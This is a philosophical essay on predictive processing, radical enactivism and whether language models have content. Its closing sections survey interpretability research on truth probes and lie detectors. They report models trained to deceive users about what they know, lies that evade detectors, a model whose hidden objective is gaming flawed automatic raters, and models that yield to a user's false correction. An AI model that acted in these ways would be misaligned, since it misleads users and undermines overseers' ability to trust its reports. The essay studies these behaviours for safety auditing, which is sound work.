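Representationalists concentrate on the estimate. The brain receives only the sensor reading and has to infer its hidden cause, the sun. A realistic brain would estimate many such causes, and the connections between its estimates would mirror how the causes affect one another. These connections make up its generative model. In 2016 the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski compared generative models to maps, because both share structure with their targets, guide action, can work when the target is absent and let their users detect errors. Daniel Williams defended a similar view in 2018. On this view, the lizard's estimate of 3.8 is slightly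 inaccurate, because the sun's strength is 4.

The prediction error does not measure this inaccuracy, since it compares a prediction with a reading and not with the sun. A lizard under a heat lamp could predict its readings perfectly and still be wrong about where the heat came from. Kiefer and Hohwy (2018) look for misrepresentation inside the system instead. They use a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

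D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p),

where p is the probability that the generative model implies for each possible cause, and q is the brain's quicker approximation. If q gives the sun 75% and a lamp 25%, while the model implies 50% for each, the divergence is about 0.19 bits. Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson replied in 2018 that a divergence of this kind measures only covariation, and so cannot measure how far a state misrepresents anything. There is also a simpler problem, which is that q and p could agree exactly and both be wrong about the lamp.

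Enactivists concentrate on action, such as walking into the shade. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld argue that the equations describe an organism and its surroundings gradually synchronising, like two pendulum clocks on the same beam. The beam explains why the clocks synchronise, so there is no need to describe each as inferring the other's motion. The three authors add that an animal often does well by changing its surroundings to fit its expectations, whereas a scientist who changed the data to fit a hypothesis would be committing fraud. A representationalist can answer that a generative model does more than a clock, because it can also run without input, as it supposedly does in dreams.

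Clark has moved somewhat towards the enactivists. In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* he writes that it may be misleading to describe perception as choosing the hypothesis that best explains the sensory data. In 2021 he, Axel Constant and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, proposed an armistice. They argued that the same mathematics describes both actions that a familiar cue triggers directly, such as stopping at a red light, and actions that an agent chooses by working out what each option would lead to. Anti-representationalists could then be right about cue-driven actions, and representationalists about deliberate ones.

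Each side has a reason to reject the compromise. Hutto and Myin would not accept that an animal without language needs content to choose between options. A representationalist could say that even stopping at a red light depends on an estimate of the light's colour, which might be wrong. The compromise is a sensible way to divide up behaviour, but the two sides disagree about what any estimate is, including the lizard's.

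### Hutto's bootstrap argument

Clark calls prediction "bootstrap heaven". Knowing some grammar helps a learner predict the next word of a sentence, and trying to predict the next word is a good way to learn grammar. The learner can always check its prediction against the word that comes next, so it can start out knowing almost nothing and improve at both.

Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, calls this bootstrap hell. His target is an analogy of Clark's, which Gärtner and Clowes (2017) retell in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*. One player guesses what another can see while walking through the first player's living room. If the guess is that there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table and there isn't, the second player objects, and otherwise keeps quiet. The players can do this because they share a language and one of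 them knows the room. A brain that has not yet learned anything has neither advantage. Hutto's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A system can predict that there is a vase on the table only if it can already represent vases.
2. Its senses can contradict this prediction only if they too deliver something with content.
3. At the start it has only its own signals, which covary with outside things but have no content.
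4. So prediction cannot be the original source of content.

Hutto does not reject predictive processing, but he distinguishes predictions with content, which people make, from expectations without content, which brains have. Piekarski (2017), in a commentary on *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, objects that the distinction breaks down in a layered model, where predictions at lower levels depend on the content of predictions at higher ones. This objection assumes that the higher levels have content, which Hutto denies. Piekarski also concedes that the hard problem of content can remain unsolved even if a state has conditions of satisfaction.

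Gärtner and Clowes give a better reply when they argue that error correction is itself a kind of selection. A brain alters models that predict badly, much as evolution removes animals that fail to reproduce. They compare this process with Luc Steels's robots, which developed a shared vocabulary because words survived only if other robots interpreted them successfully. A state's content would then depend on everything the individual has encountered, up to its latest correction, not just on what its ancestors encountered. This brings content closer to the mechanism working now. But it does not help with the heat lamp example, because error correction selects for predicting readings, and a brain can predict readings correctly while getting their cause wrong.

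### Korbak's reply

Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, seems to have been the first to use neural language models against Hutto and Myin. He argues that their position fails because unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data, can arrive at representations with content, and because their own account of how content emerged assumes an equivalent bootstrapping.

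The language models that Korbak cites range from the word vectors of 2013 to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The case against step 1 is that a language model that starts with no state for plural subjects may develop one even though it is trained only to predict the next word.

Clark describes a similar result with images. Geoffrey Hinton built a network that learned to generate handwritten digits from unlabelled examples. After some further tuning, it could classify new examples better than standard networks of the time, except those designed specially for the task.

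Hutto can accept all of this, because his argument conflates two questions: how a system with only its own signals can learn anything about what causes them, and why anything it learns should be true or false. Korbak's examples answer the first question very well. They answer the second, which is about content, only for someone who already thinks that a state has content if it tracks plural subjects and the network uses it.

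### Whether an autoencoder repays the loan

Research on another kind of network tests this verdict. Daniel Dennett warned that a theorist who calls a brain state a signal takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a signal needs a reader who can understand it. In *Debt-free intelligence*, Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues identify four such loans in theories that say the brain decodes messages from the world. The brain would have to know beforehand what the messages could be about, how likely each one is, how things in the world affect the senses, and how the code works. If it needs this knowledge to perceive, it could not learn it by perceiving.

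An ordinary autoencoder, unlike a sparse one, learns to copy its input through a middle layer with fewer units than the input. Suppose each picture is a ten-by-ten grid of pixels with a vertical line filling one column. The picture consists of 100 numbers, but anyone who knows which column the line is in can redraw it. An autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer can learn to pass on little more than the line's position, even though the training data has no labels for the lines.

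Davies-Barton and colleagues agree that autoencoders escape the problem of loans. But they think the network has become attuned to structure in its input, as James Gibson thought animals are attuned to patterns in the light and sound around them, and so needs no code book, not even one it wrote itself. A network that learns without prior knowledge therefore helps Korbak answer Hutto's worry about getting started, but it fits anti-representationalism equally well. The autoencoder's standard of success is also narrow, since the network succeeds by copying its input even when what looks like a line is a scratch on the camera lens.

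### Two calls and two predators

Korbak's other objection concerns Hutto and Myin's view that content arose with shared linguistic practices. The first people to take part in these practices had no content, so they too must have bootstrapped their way from contentless responses to claims. Hutto and Myin reply that this is not circular, because creatures with Ur-intentionality can join in a practice without yet representing anything. This is a fair defence, but it weakens the bootstrap argument. If a community can start without content and end with it, Hutto must explain why a system that predicts cannot. Salay (2019), in *Learning How to Represent*, makes this harder to explain. Her account is meant to complement enactivism, but she holds that simple associative learning, in an architecture that supports bootstrapping, is enough to make something a user of representations.

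Korbak illustrates his case with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later used to model how signals evolve. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call them referential games, as *Biology and Compositionality* notes. According to *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025), many other models of how conventions form rely on feedback, such as pointing, to confirm that the receiver grasped the sender's meaning. Those models cannot explain the origin of content, because the sender has a meaning in mind from the start, whereas Skyrms's games need only a reward.

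A simple example has two monkeys, a lookout and a forager. The lookout sees leopards and eagles equally often, and each time makes call A or call B. The forager hears the call and either climbs a tree, which is safe from leopards, or hides in a bush, which is safe from eagles. At first both monkeys choose at random, so the forager is safe half the time. After each success, both become more likely to repeat what they did.

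Suppose the first success is leopard, A, climb. If each choice started with a weight of 1 and success adds 1, the lookout now answers a leopard with A two times in three, and the forager answers A by climbing two times in three. B still leads to climbing half the time. The chance that the forager is safe from the next leopard is therefore

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18,

or about 61%. In 2009 Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved that in a game like this one the players are certain to approach a perfect code in the long run. It may be this code or the reverse, with A for eagles.

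Skyrms measures what a signal tells the receiver by how it changes the probability of each state:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

In the perfect code, A raises the probability of a leopard from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit, and rules out an eagle. This looks like the content "there is a leopard". But if the lookout gives the wrong call one time in ten, A raises the probability of a leopard only to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits, and no longer rules out an eagle. On this measure, a call of A when there is an eagle is one of the less common cases that the signal covers, not a false signal, so the disjunction problem returns.

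The measure also leaves out the forager, so A would carry exactly as many bits if the forager were deaf. *Signals that make a difference* points out that the measure captures how much information a signal carries but not whether information flows through the network.

Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have proposed solving this by looking at why the signal persists. The monkeys keep using A because it gets the forager up a tree when there is a leopard, which gives the call a standard by which using it for an eagle is a mistake. But A might then be the instruction "climb" rather than a claim about leopards, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and a game with two predators and two responses cannot settle which it is. A would be better interpreted as a claim if monkeys combined it with other information, so that on hearing it a monkey in a tree stayed put, one on the ground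 climbed, and one with young went to fetch them.

The monkeys in the simple game certainly coordinate, and we can explain how without saying that their calls are true or false. In *The philosophical interpretation of language game theory*, Zangwill thinks the main virtue of such accounts of linguistic meaning is their psychological economy. That economy suits Hutto and Myin, who already describe neural activity as keeping an organism connected with features of the world without representing them. But in an earlier paper, *Scaffolded Minds And The Evolution Of Content In Signaling Pathways* (2015), Korbak argued that Hutto and Myin have to explain language purely as a way of guiding joint action, and that signalling between cells should then give rise to content too. To resist this conclusion, they have to say what human practices add to coordination.

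### Predicting text without acting on it

Next-token training resembles predictive processing in how it measures error. The loss for each token, −log P, is what predictive-processing theorists call surprisal, and in both cases the signal that corrects the learner comes from the input itself.

In the lizard, however, the error changes the estimate during perception, whereas in a transformer it changes only the weights, and only during training. After training, a model processing a text still makes a prediction at every token, but nothing compares these predictions with the tokens that follow.

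A model in pretraining also cannot act. If it gives "rain" most of the probability and the text continues with "snow", its next input is "snow" whatever it predicted. The lizard could make its prediction come true by walking into the shade. Bruineberg and colleagues' reading depends on this ability to act, because they explain prediction by what an organism does to stay attuned to its surroundings. In pretraining, the model adjusts to the text but cannot change it. An enactivist can still say that the model has become attuned to its text, as Davies-Barton and colleagues say of autoencoders. The representationalist reading loses less, since a representation can be accurate even if the system that has it cannot act, although the model may represent the text and not the world.

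The difference narrows after pretraining. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message has changed its own input. But developers usually train such models on whether they complete the task, not on how well they predict the message.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests a way to test whether acting matters. They raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a small arena, and its harness moved a basket carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked learned to guide their movements properly by sight. Researchers could similarly let one copy of a network choose its input and train another copy to predict a recording of that input. Enactivists should expect the active copy to develop a code organised around what it can do, and the passive copy to do worse when it first has to act.

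## Language, shared practice and the content of language models

Predicting well does not by itself give a network states that are true or false. Hutto and Myin instead trace content to practices in which people make claims and hold one another to them. Language models learn from text that people wrote as part of these practices, and they now converse, respond to corrections and carry out tasks with people. Radical enactivists therefore have to say whether a model can acquire content the way they think a child does.

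### How a child comes to make claims

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, think philosophers will make little progress in explaining content until they stop assuming that every state directed at something has it. The assumption is especially awkward for anyone who traces content to social practices. Hutto and Myin set out the difficulty as three claims:

1. Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
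2. Cognition requires being directed at things.
3. Being directed at things requires content.

If all three claims were true, nobody could take part in a practice without already having content, so content could not have come from practices. Hutto and Myin reject the third, since Ur-intentionality is directedness without content.

Suppose a toddler says "dog" whenever she sees a furry animal. Adults smile when it is a dog and correct her when it is a cat, and she gradually stops saying it when she sees cats. So far the adults have only shaped a response, as they might shape a parrot's. Later she corrects her brother, asks whether a wolf is a dog, and admits a mistake that nobody else had noticed. She now treats "That's a dog" as something that could be false even if everyone accepted it. Hutto and Myin, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Huw Price, say that speakers who make this change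 bind themselves to "standards beyond themselves".

Myin and van den Herik (2020) argue in *A twofold tale of one mind* that the change puts nothing new inside the child's head. They compare making a claim to giving checkmate. Moving a piece of wood can be checkmate only because people play chess, and making sounds can be making a claim only where people have practices of telling the truth. On their view, the content belongs to the activity, and no inner state carries it, even in an adult. Their answer to Martin Weichold, who asked how a contentless mind that handles walking could interact with a contentful one that intends to reach the theatre, is that there is only one mind, which belongs to a person who has learned several kinds of skill.

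### Does practice explain truth?

Lawrence Shapiro, like Miłkowski, objects that the hard problem of content would also defeat Hutto and Myin's own account. Hutto and Myin answer by drawing on the sciences of social life. They call this approach relaxed naturalism because it lets philosophy and science constrain each other without reducing one to the other.

Hutto and Myin are entitled to use those sciences, but they still need to explain the hardest step, which is how a practice of mutual correction gives rise to a standard that the whole community can fail to meet. Suppose everyone in a village calls whales fish and corrects anyone who disagrees. The villagers are all wrong, so the standard for "Whales are fish" cannot simply be what the community accepts. Part of the answer may be that the villagers also have ways of checking, and would change their minds if someone cut open a whale and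 found lungs. But Hutto and Myin themselves describe their account as a broad outline.

Richard Menary and others object that a sharp line between contentless and contentful minds breaks the continuity of evolution. Hutto and Myin reply that their account includes a change of direction but no gap. Myin and van den Herik offer the analogy of masons, who can build a house or a cathedral from the same stone by similar steps, although people can do things in a cathedral that they cannot do in a house.

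In *From Deed to Word*, the enactivist Moyal-Sharrock (2019) also rejects the kink. She regards language as an extension of action that differs from animal communication only in degree. She concludes that misrepresentation and arbitrary symbols both exist outside human language. Small male field crickets attract females with calls that normally signal a large body. Vervet monkeys bark for leopards, cough for eagles and chutter for snakes, though these sounds do not resemble the predators.

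Hutto and Myin can describe the cricket as they describe the frog that snaps at a pellet. The call usually covaries with size and this time does not, but no cricket disputes or retracts it. A great ape that plans a deception is a harder case, because it seems to take account of what another animal will notice. In reply to Moyal-Sharrock, *Keeping cognition kinky* argues that creatures capable of full contentful thought differ qualitatively from others, and that older abilities growing more elaborate cannot explain the difference. If Moyal-Sharrock is right, the question of whether a language model has content may also have no sharp answer.

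Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, argues that Hutto and Satne must either explain how contentful states simpler than beliefs arose or deny that such states exist. Hutto denies that they exist, so the whole account depends on his claim that basic minds have no content.

### A model that changes its answer

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* discusses a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia. When the user points out that the capital is Canberra, the model writes that the user is right and apologises. The correction is now part of its input, which makes words that fit the correction more probable. Philosophers can agree on this mechanism and still disagree about whether the model's original answer was a false claim and, if so, who made it.

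### Content through participation

Some philosophers hold that the model said something false about Sydney because it had joined a community that uses the name "Sydney" for that city. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen support this view with the example of Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him, because a chain of earlier uses links her use of the name to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text also have a history of meaningful use, so the model can use them to refer to the same things.

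*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) lists this view as one of five standard positions. Some theorists think models have only syntax. Others think they have inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions, such as the one that lets us infer "vehicle" from "car". The rest think models also refer to things, and attribute this to an inner world model, chains of communication like Lucy's, or the human feedback that chatbots receive.

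Søgaard defends a sixth position, that world models and communicative chains both contribute. He thinks chains alone are too permissive, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be connected to the same authors as a fluent one. He therefore also looks for a world model that covers a sizeable share of everyday concepts, a condition he uses to exclude the Watt governor. Part of his evidence that models go beyond inferential meaning is that programs can match words across two languages without a dictionary, by aligning the geometry of the word vectors. This is good evidence of shared structure, but Hutto and Myin would deny that it amounts to content, as they would with other structural matches.

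Søgaard also argues against the view that only chatbots refer to things. If a model worked so well in conversation that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, the chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer to anything. Later copies of each would differ in the same way. Søgaard finds this absurd. But philosophers who base content on history already accept such results, since they think a frog with no evolutionary past could lack content that an identical, evolved frog has. Radical enactivists should not find it absurd either, because the same movement of a piece of wood is checkmate in a game but not on a shop counter.

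### Content for readers only

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that neither of the model's answers about Australia was true or false. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners assume she means the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what she said.

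They then argue that a language model cannot have such intentions, not even unspoken ones. One reason they give is that the model encodes "bat" the same way whatever the word means. This is true only of the word's input vector, before attention adds information from the surrounding words.

They have a better argument about an imaginary community whose members write exactly the same texts as English speakers but mean something quite different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on the English speakers' texts, so nothing inside a model can determine what its words mean. This is a serious objection to anyone who derives reference from a world model alone. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the point and say that the two models' words differ in meaning because the words come from different communities.

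Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy borrows the name "Peano" only because she intends, at least implicitly, to use it as her source did. Saul Kripke made a similar point about someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a general intention to belong to a linguistic community is enough, and they see no clear argument that a model could not have it. The two sides thus disagree mainly about how little can count as an intention.

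Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the user who reads "Canberra" treats the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They compare this to reading words that an ant has accidentally traced in sand, and call the meaning the reader finds there "ersatz meaning". People can still learn from such text, as a traveller who trusted the model's corrected answer would learn the name of the capital.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, also attribute the model's success to what readers contribute, but they reject the sharp division between form and meaning. Following Wittgenstein, they think meaning depends on how people use words in their lives. Some of that use leaves patterns in text, which a model can recombine into something that makes sense to people. Durt and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, a survey question about strange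 experiences during the Covid pandemic. Its answer described increased anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and it reads like a real participant's because many people describe such experiences in similar phrases. They would presumably explain the model's apology about Canberra in the same way, since people who accept a correction often write something like it.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that when a user talks with a language model, only the user is really using language. Enactivists often call this activity "languaging", to stress that it is something people do together rather than a finished object that a data set could capture. Birhane and McGann say that it requires a body, active participation and precariousness, meaning that the speaker has something to lose. A model does not meet the last requirement, because it loses nothing if the conversation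 ends. They illustrate all three requirements with "algospeak", the substitute words that people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People who need to talk about suicide have a reason to invent a word and enough shared experience to understand the words others invent.

Some of their other evidence is dated. They show ChatGPT losing track of a conversation in April 2023, and they suggest that models rarely ask for clarification, whereas people do so about every 84 seconds. Developers can train models to do better at both. Their argument about precariousness doesn't depend on such failures, but it concerns what it takes to be an agent, and a text can have content without being an agent. For example, a birth certificate has nothing to lose, but it has content and can be false because people issue certificates and rely on them. This example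 supports the view that a model's text has content, but it doesn't show that the content comes from the model.

### Following a standard without owning it

Leighton tries to accommodate both sides. He says the model is sensitive to norms, because it adjusts its output when a user points out an error, but is not responsible to them, because it does not recognise the claim about Sydney as its own commitment. If asked again in a new conversation, it may give the same wrong answer. Its text still counts as a claim because people can challenge it, draw conclusions from it and check it against the world. But the responsibility lies with the developers, the companies that deploy the model and the users.

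Leighton adapts Price's distinction between two ways of being a representation. Something can represent through its role in reasoning, as when the sentence "Canberra is the capital" rules out "Sydney is the capital", or by tracking something outside it, as a fuel gauge does. He thinks models produce sentences that represent in the first way, and that whether these sentences are also about the world depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. On his own minimal proposal, they are about the world if people are entitled to treat them that way, which requires a practice in which evidence can force people to withdraw a claim. This also explains how the villagers could all be wrong about whales, provided their practice allows the whales' lungs to count as evidence against what they believe.

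Leighton's evidence that models do not own their claims is less convincing. A person with severe amnesia might say that Australia's capital is Sydney, accept that it is Canberra, and say "Sydney" again the next day, but would have made a false claim both times. Leighton adds that storing earlier statements would not be enough, because the model would also have to treat them as commitments and resolve any conflict between them. That requirement is reasonable, but it seems that an engineered system could meet it. He says in one place that better training will not supply the missing capacity, and in another that he is describing only current systems. If he means that responsibility requires self-conscious awareness, no test of a model's consistency could show that the model is responsible for its claims.

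### What radical enactivism implies

Leighton's answer fits Hutto and Myin's own premises best. Hutto and Myin hold that public practice sets the standards of truth, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false as a sentence of English, whatever produced it. Similarly, a chess program can deliver checkmate without caring about the game. But Myin and van den Herik say that content arises only when socially interacting individuals with basic abilities take up truth-telling practices, and a model did not acquire language that way. On this reading, people can correctly call the model's text false, but the model has not made a claim.

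The premises support a firmer conclusion about the model's internal states. Myin and van den Herik deny that inner states carry content even in human speakers, so on their view taking part in a practice could not give content to a model's activations. A radical enactivist could therefore accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about names and still deny that any feature in the network is true or false of Canberra.

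Radical enactivists leave open whether a learner must go through a stage of contentless coping or needs only the abilities that children gain from it. This question is separate from whether a network could have Ur-intentionality.

In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Tom Froese poses a choice between accepting sense-making without a living body and accepting linguistic competence without sense-making. He, Durt and Fuchs had previously argued that models produce meaningful text without understanding, but he now prefers the first option and would rather call models a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. He worries that if linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making, enactivists will find it harder to maintain that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

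Hutto and Myin can more easily accept that competence does not require sense-making, because they tie content to practices rather than to life. But they deny content to basic minds partly because we don't need it to explain what such minds do. If we can also explain a model's conversation without content, someone could use the same argument against content in human conversation. Their best reply is that the explanation of the model's answer does involve content at an earlier stage. The model writes "Canberra" because many people wrote it, and they wrote it because they took it to be true.

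A researcher could test how far a model is bound by a standard of truth by reversing the exchange about Australia. The model answers "Canberra", and the user insists that the capital is Sydney. If the model apologises and changes its answer, it is guided by the user's approval, as the toddler was when she said "dog" to please adults. It would come closer to the child's later behaviour if it kept to "Canberra", pointed out that parliament sits there, and corrected a document in which it had earlier written "Sydney". Hutto and Myin would then have to grant that the model had mastered the practice or say what the child has that the model still lacks.

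## Reading beliefs and goals from a model's internals

If a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model may change its answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney". It may now treat Sydney as the capital, or it may only be going along with the user, and its reply is the same in both cases. Many researchers therefore want to read a model's beliefs and goals from its activations rather than rely on what it writes.

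### From features to beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this project as a search for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Suppose a bank's model has active features for loans, for refusals and for a certain ethnic group. These features alone don't show whether the model is registering that banks often refuse loans to this group or aiming to refuse them. To tell which, a researcher has to know how the model combines these concepts and what attitude it takes to the result.

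Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought logger", a program that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing tools are far from doing this, since it is unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Even a feature active whenever a model flatters people might be a concept of flattery, a goal of flattering, or part of what makes the model flatter.

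Chemero might object, as he did about the governor, that the equations already explain everything a network does. Chalmers answers that such an explanation would give no reasons and would miss general patterns. He is also willing to say that a thermostat has goals and representations in a broad sense, and hardly anyone needs to reject the project by that standard. Egan could treat the log as a gloss, and Hutto and Myin could read it as a summary of what the system tends to do.

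### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a higher bar. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- Uniformity: researchers can decode it in the same way for different subjects.
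- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A researcher can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence c in the two possibilities should satisfy

c(even) + c(odd) = 1.

To test whether a model uses its representation of truth, a researcher could edit the model's state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model uses that representation, it should then stop recommending an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Uniformity, which means representing truth the same way across subjects, is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model might track truth differently in every subject, but then a probe tested on geography would not help with chemistry.

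Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. On one view they discuss, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, whatever is going on inside it. They think the behaviour of language models in games suggests planning towards goals, but they leave open whether models' outputs are stable enough for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation.

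### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

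*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark 2023) responded with better test sentences. It included negated statements partly because their truth can differ from their likelihood. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. In the larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

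They also tested whether the models used these directions, by adding them to the activations for false statements and subtracting them for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences about cities, and applied it to the Spanish statements. This direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction found from the same sentences by a standard statistical method scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

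Even a successful intervention does not prove that a direction is labelled correctly. A direction that separated likely from unlikely nonfactual text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in this test. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true statements about Spanish words are also likely.

### A thousand statements

Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Suppose truth and common opinion agree on 900 of a researcher's 1,000 statements, such as "Paris is in France", and differ on the other 100, such as the popular myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

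Just as a probe for red caps could pass as a detector of poison, a probe that reads only common opinion gets 900 statements right and looks like a 90% accurate truth detector. So does a noisy truth probe that gets one statement in ten wrong, whether or not the statement is contested:

opinion probe: 900 + 0 = 900

noisy truth probe: 810 + 90 = 900.

The researcher can tell the truth probe from the opinion probe only by using the 100 contested statements, of which the truth probe gets 90 right and the opinion probe gets none. If the researcher had tested only uncontroversial statements, the opinion probe would have scored 100% and looked like the better truth detector. Checking for coherence would not help much, since common opinion is also fairly coherent.

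Scoring a belief probe is harder still, because a model can have false beliefs. Suppose the model shares the mistaken common opinion on 60 of the 100 contested statements. A perfect probe for its beliefs would then score 940 out of 1,000 as a truth detector, and its 60 apparent errors would be correct readings of what the model believes. To recognize them as correct, the researcher needs separate evidence of the model's beliefs. The obvious evidence is the model's answers when it has no reason to mislead anyone, so she is relying on its words again.

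### Lies told in character

A lie is usually defined as an assertion that the speaker does not believe. Williams and colleagues point out that a lie detector for language models therefore seems to presuppose that models have beliefs, which is controversial. In practice, researchers identify lies by the model's behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

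Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer as an assistant. They then scored probes from earlier work by how often each probe ranked a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen lie, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

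On Llama 3.3 70B, most of these probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every lie followed an instruction to play a character and no honest answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after that instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

Another test checked whether probes tracked truth rather than obedience. In one question, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, above "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on questions like this, and the exception failed other tests. These questions serve the same purpose as the 100 contested statements. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included correct but disobedient answers, and it never scored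 below 0.90 on the characters in any of the three models. They expect researchers to find more such confusions. In one model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

A probe that follows the flat-earther may be correctly reading the beliefs of the character the model is currently playing. Von Klinski and colleagues want the probe to follow the assistant's beliefs instead, for safety, since users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. That is sensible for a safety test, but they are choosing whose beliefs the probe should read rather than discovering it.

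### Models trained to deceive

A model might also learn to deceive during training, without being instructed to. For *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

Such a model is lying only if it believes the user is a woman. It might instead have learned to give the denial automatically, so Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training. The two gender models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief in 78% of these new cases.

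The researchers compared these models with models that had simply received instructions to lie. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears:

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
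| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues trained each detector afresh for every model, so the drop did not come from applying old detectors to new models. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the same deception about gender, so the training probably made the lies harder to detect. A separate language model that judged the written reasoning did best, with 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the lie. They also corrected an influential result from 2025, in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the correction, which fixed a problem in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

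Their work also shows how hard it is to test a lie detector. Researchers need to know what the model believes, and finding that out is already a kind of lie detection, so they can build tests only from lies that some method can expose.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that only tends to accompany lying. They think the strong hope is well beyond current methods and the weak one is plausible.

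### Looking for hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues note that even an honest model could have a harmful goal that it is not aware enough of to report, so auditors also look for goals directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of writing whatever flawed automatic raters would score highly. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three identified the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to bring out the behaviour.

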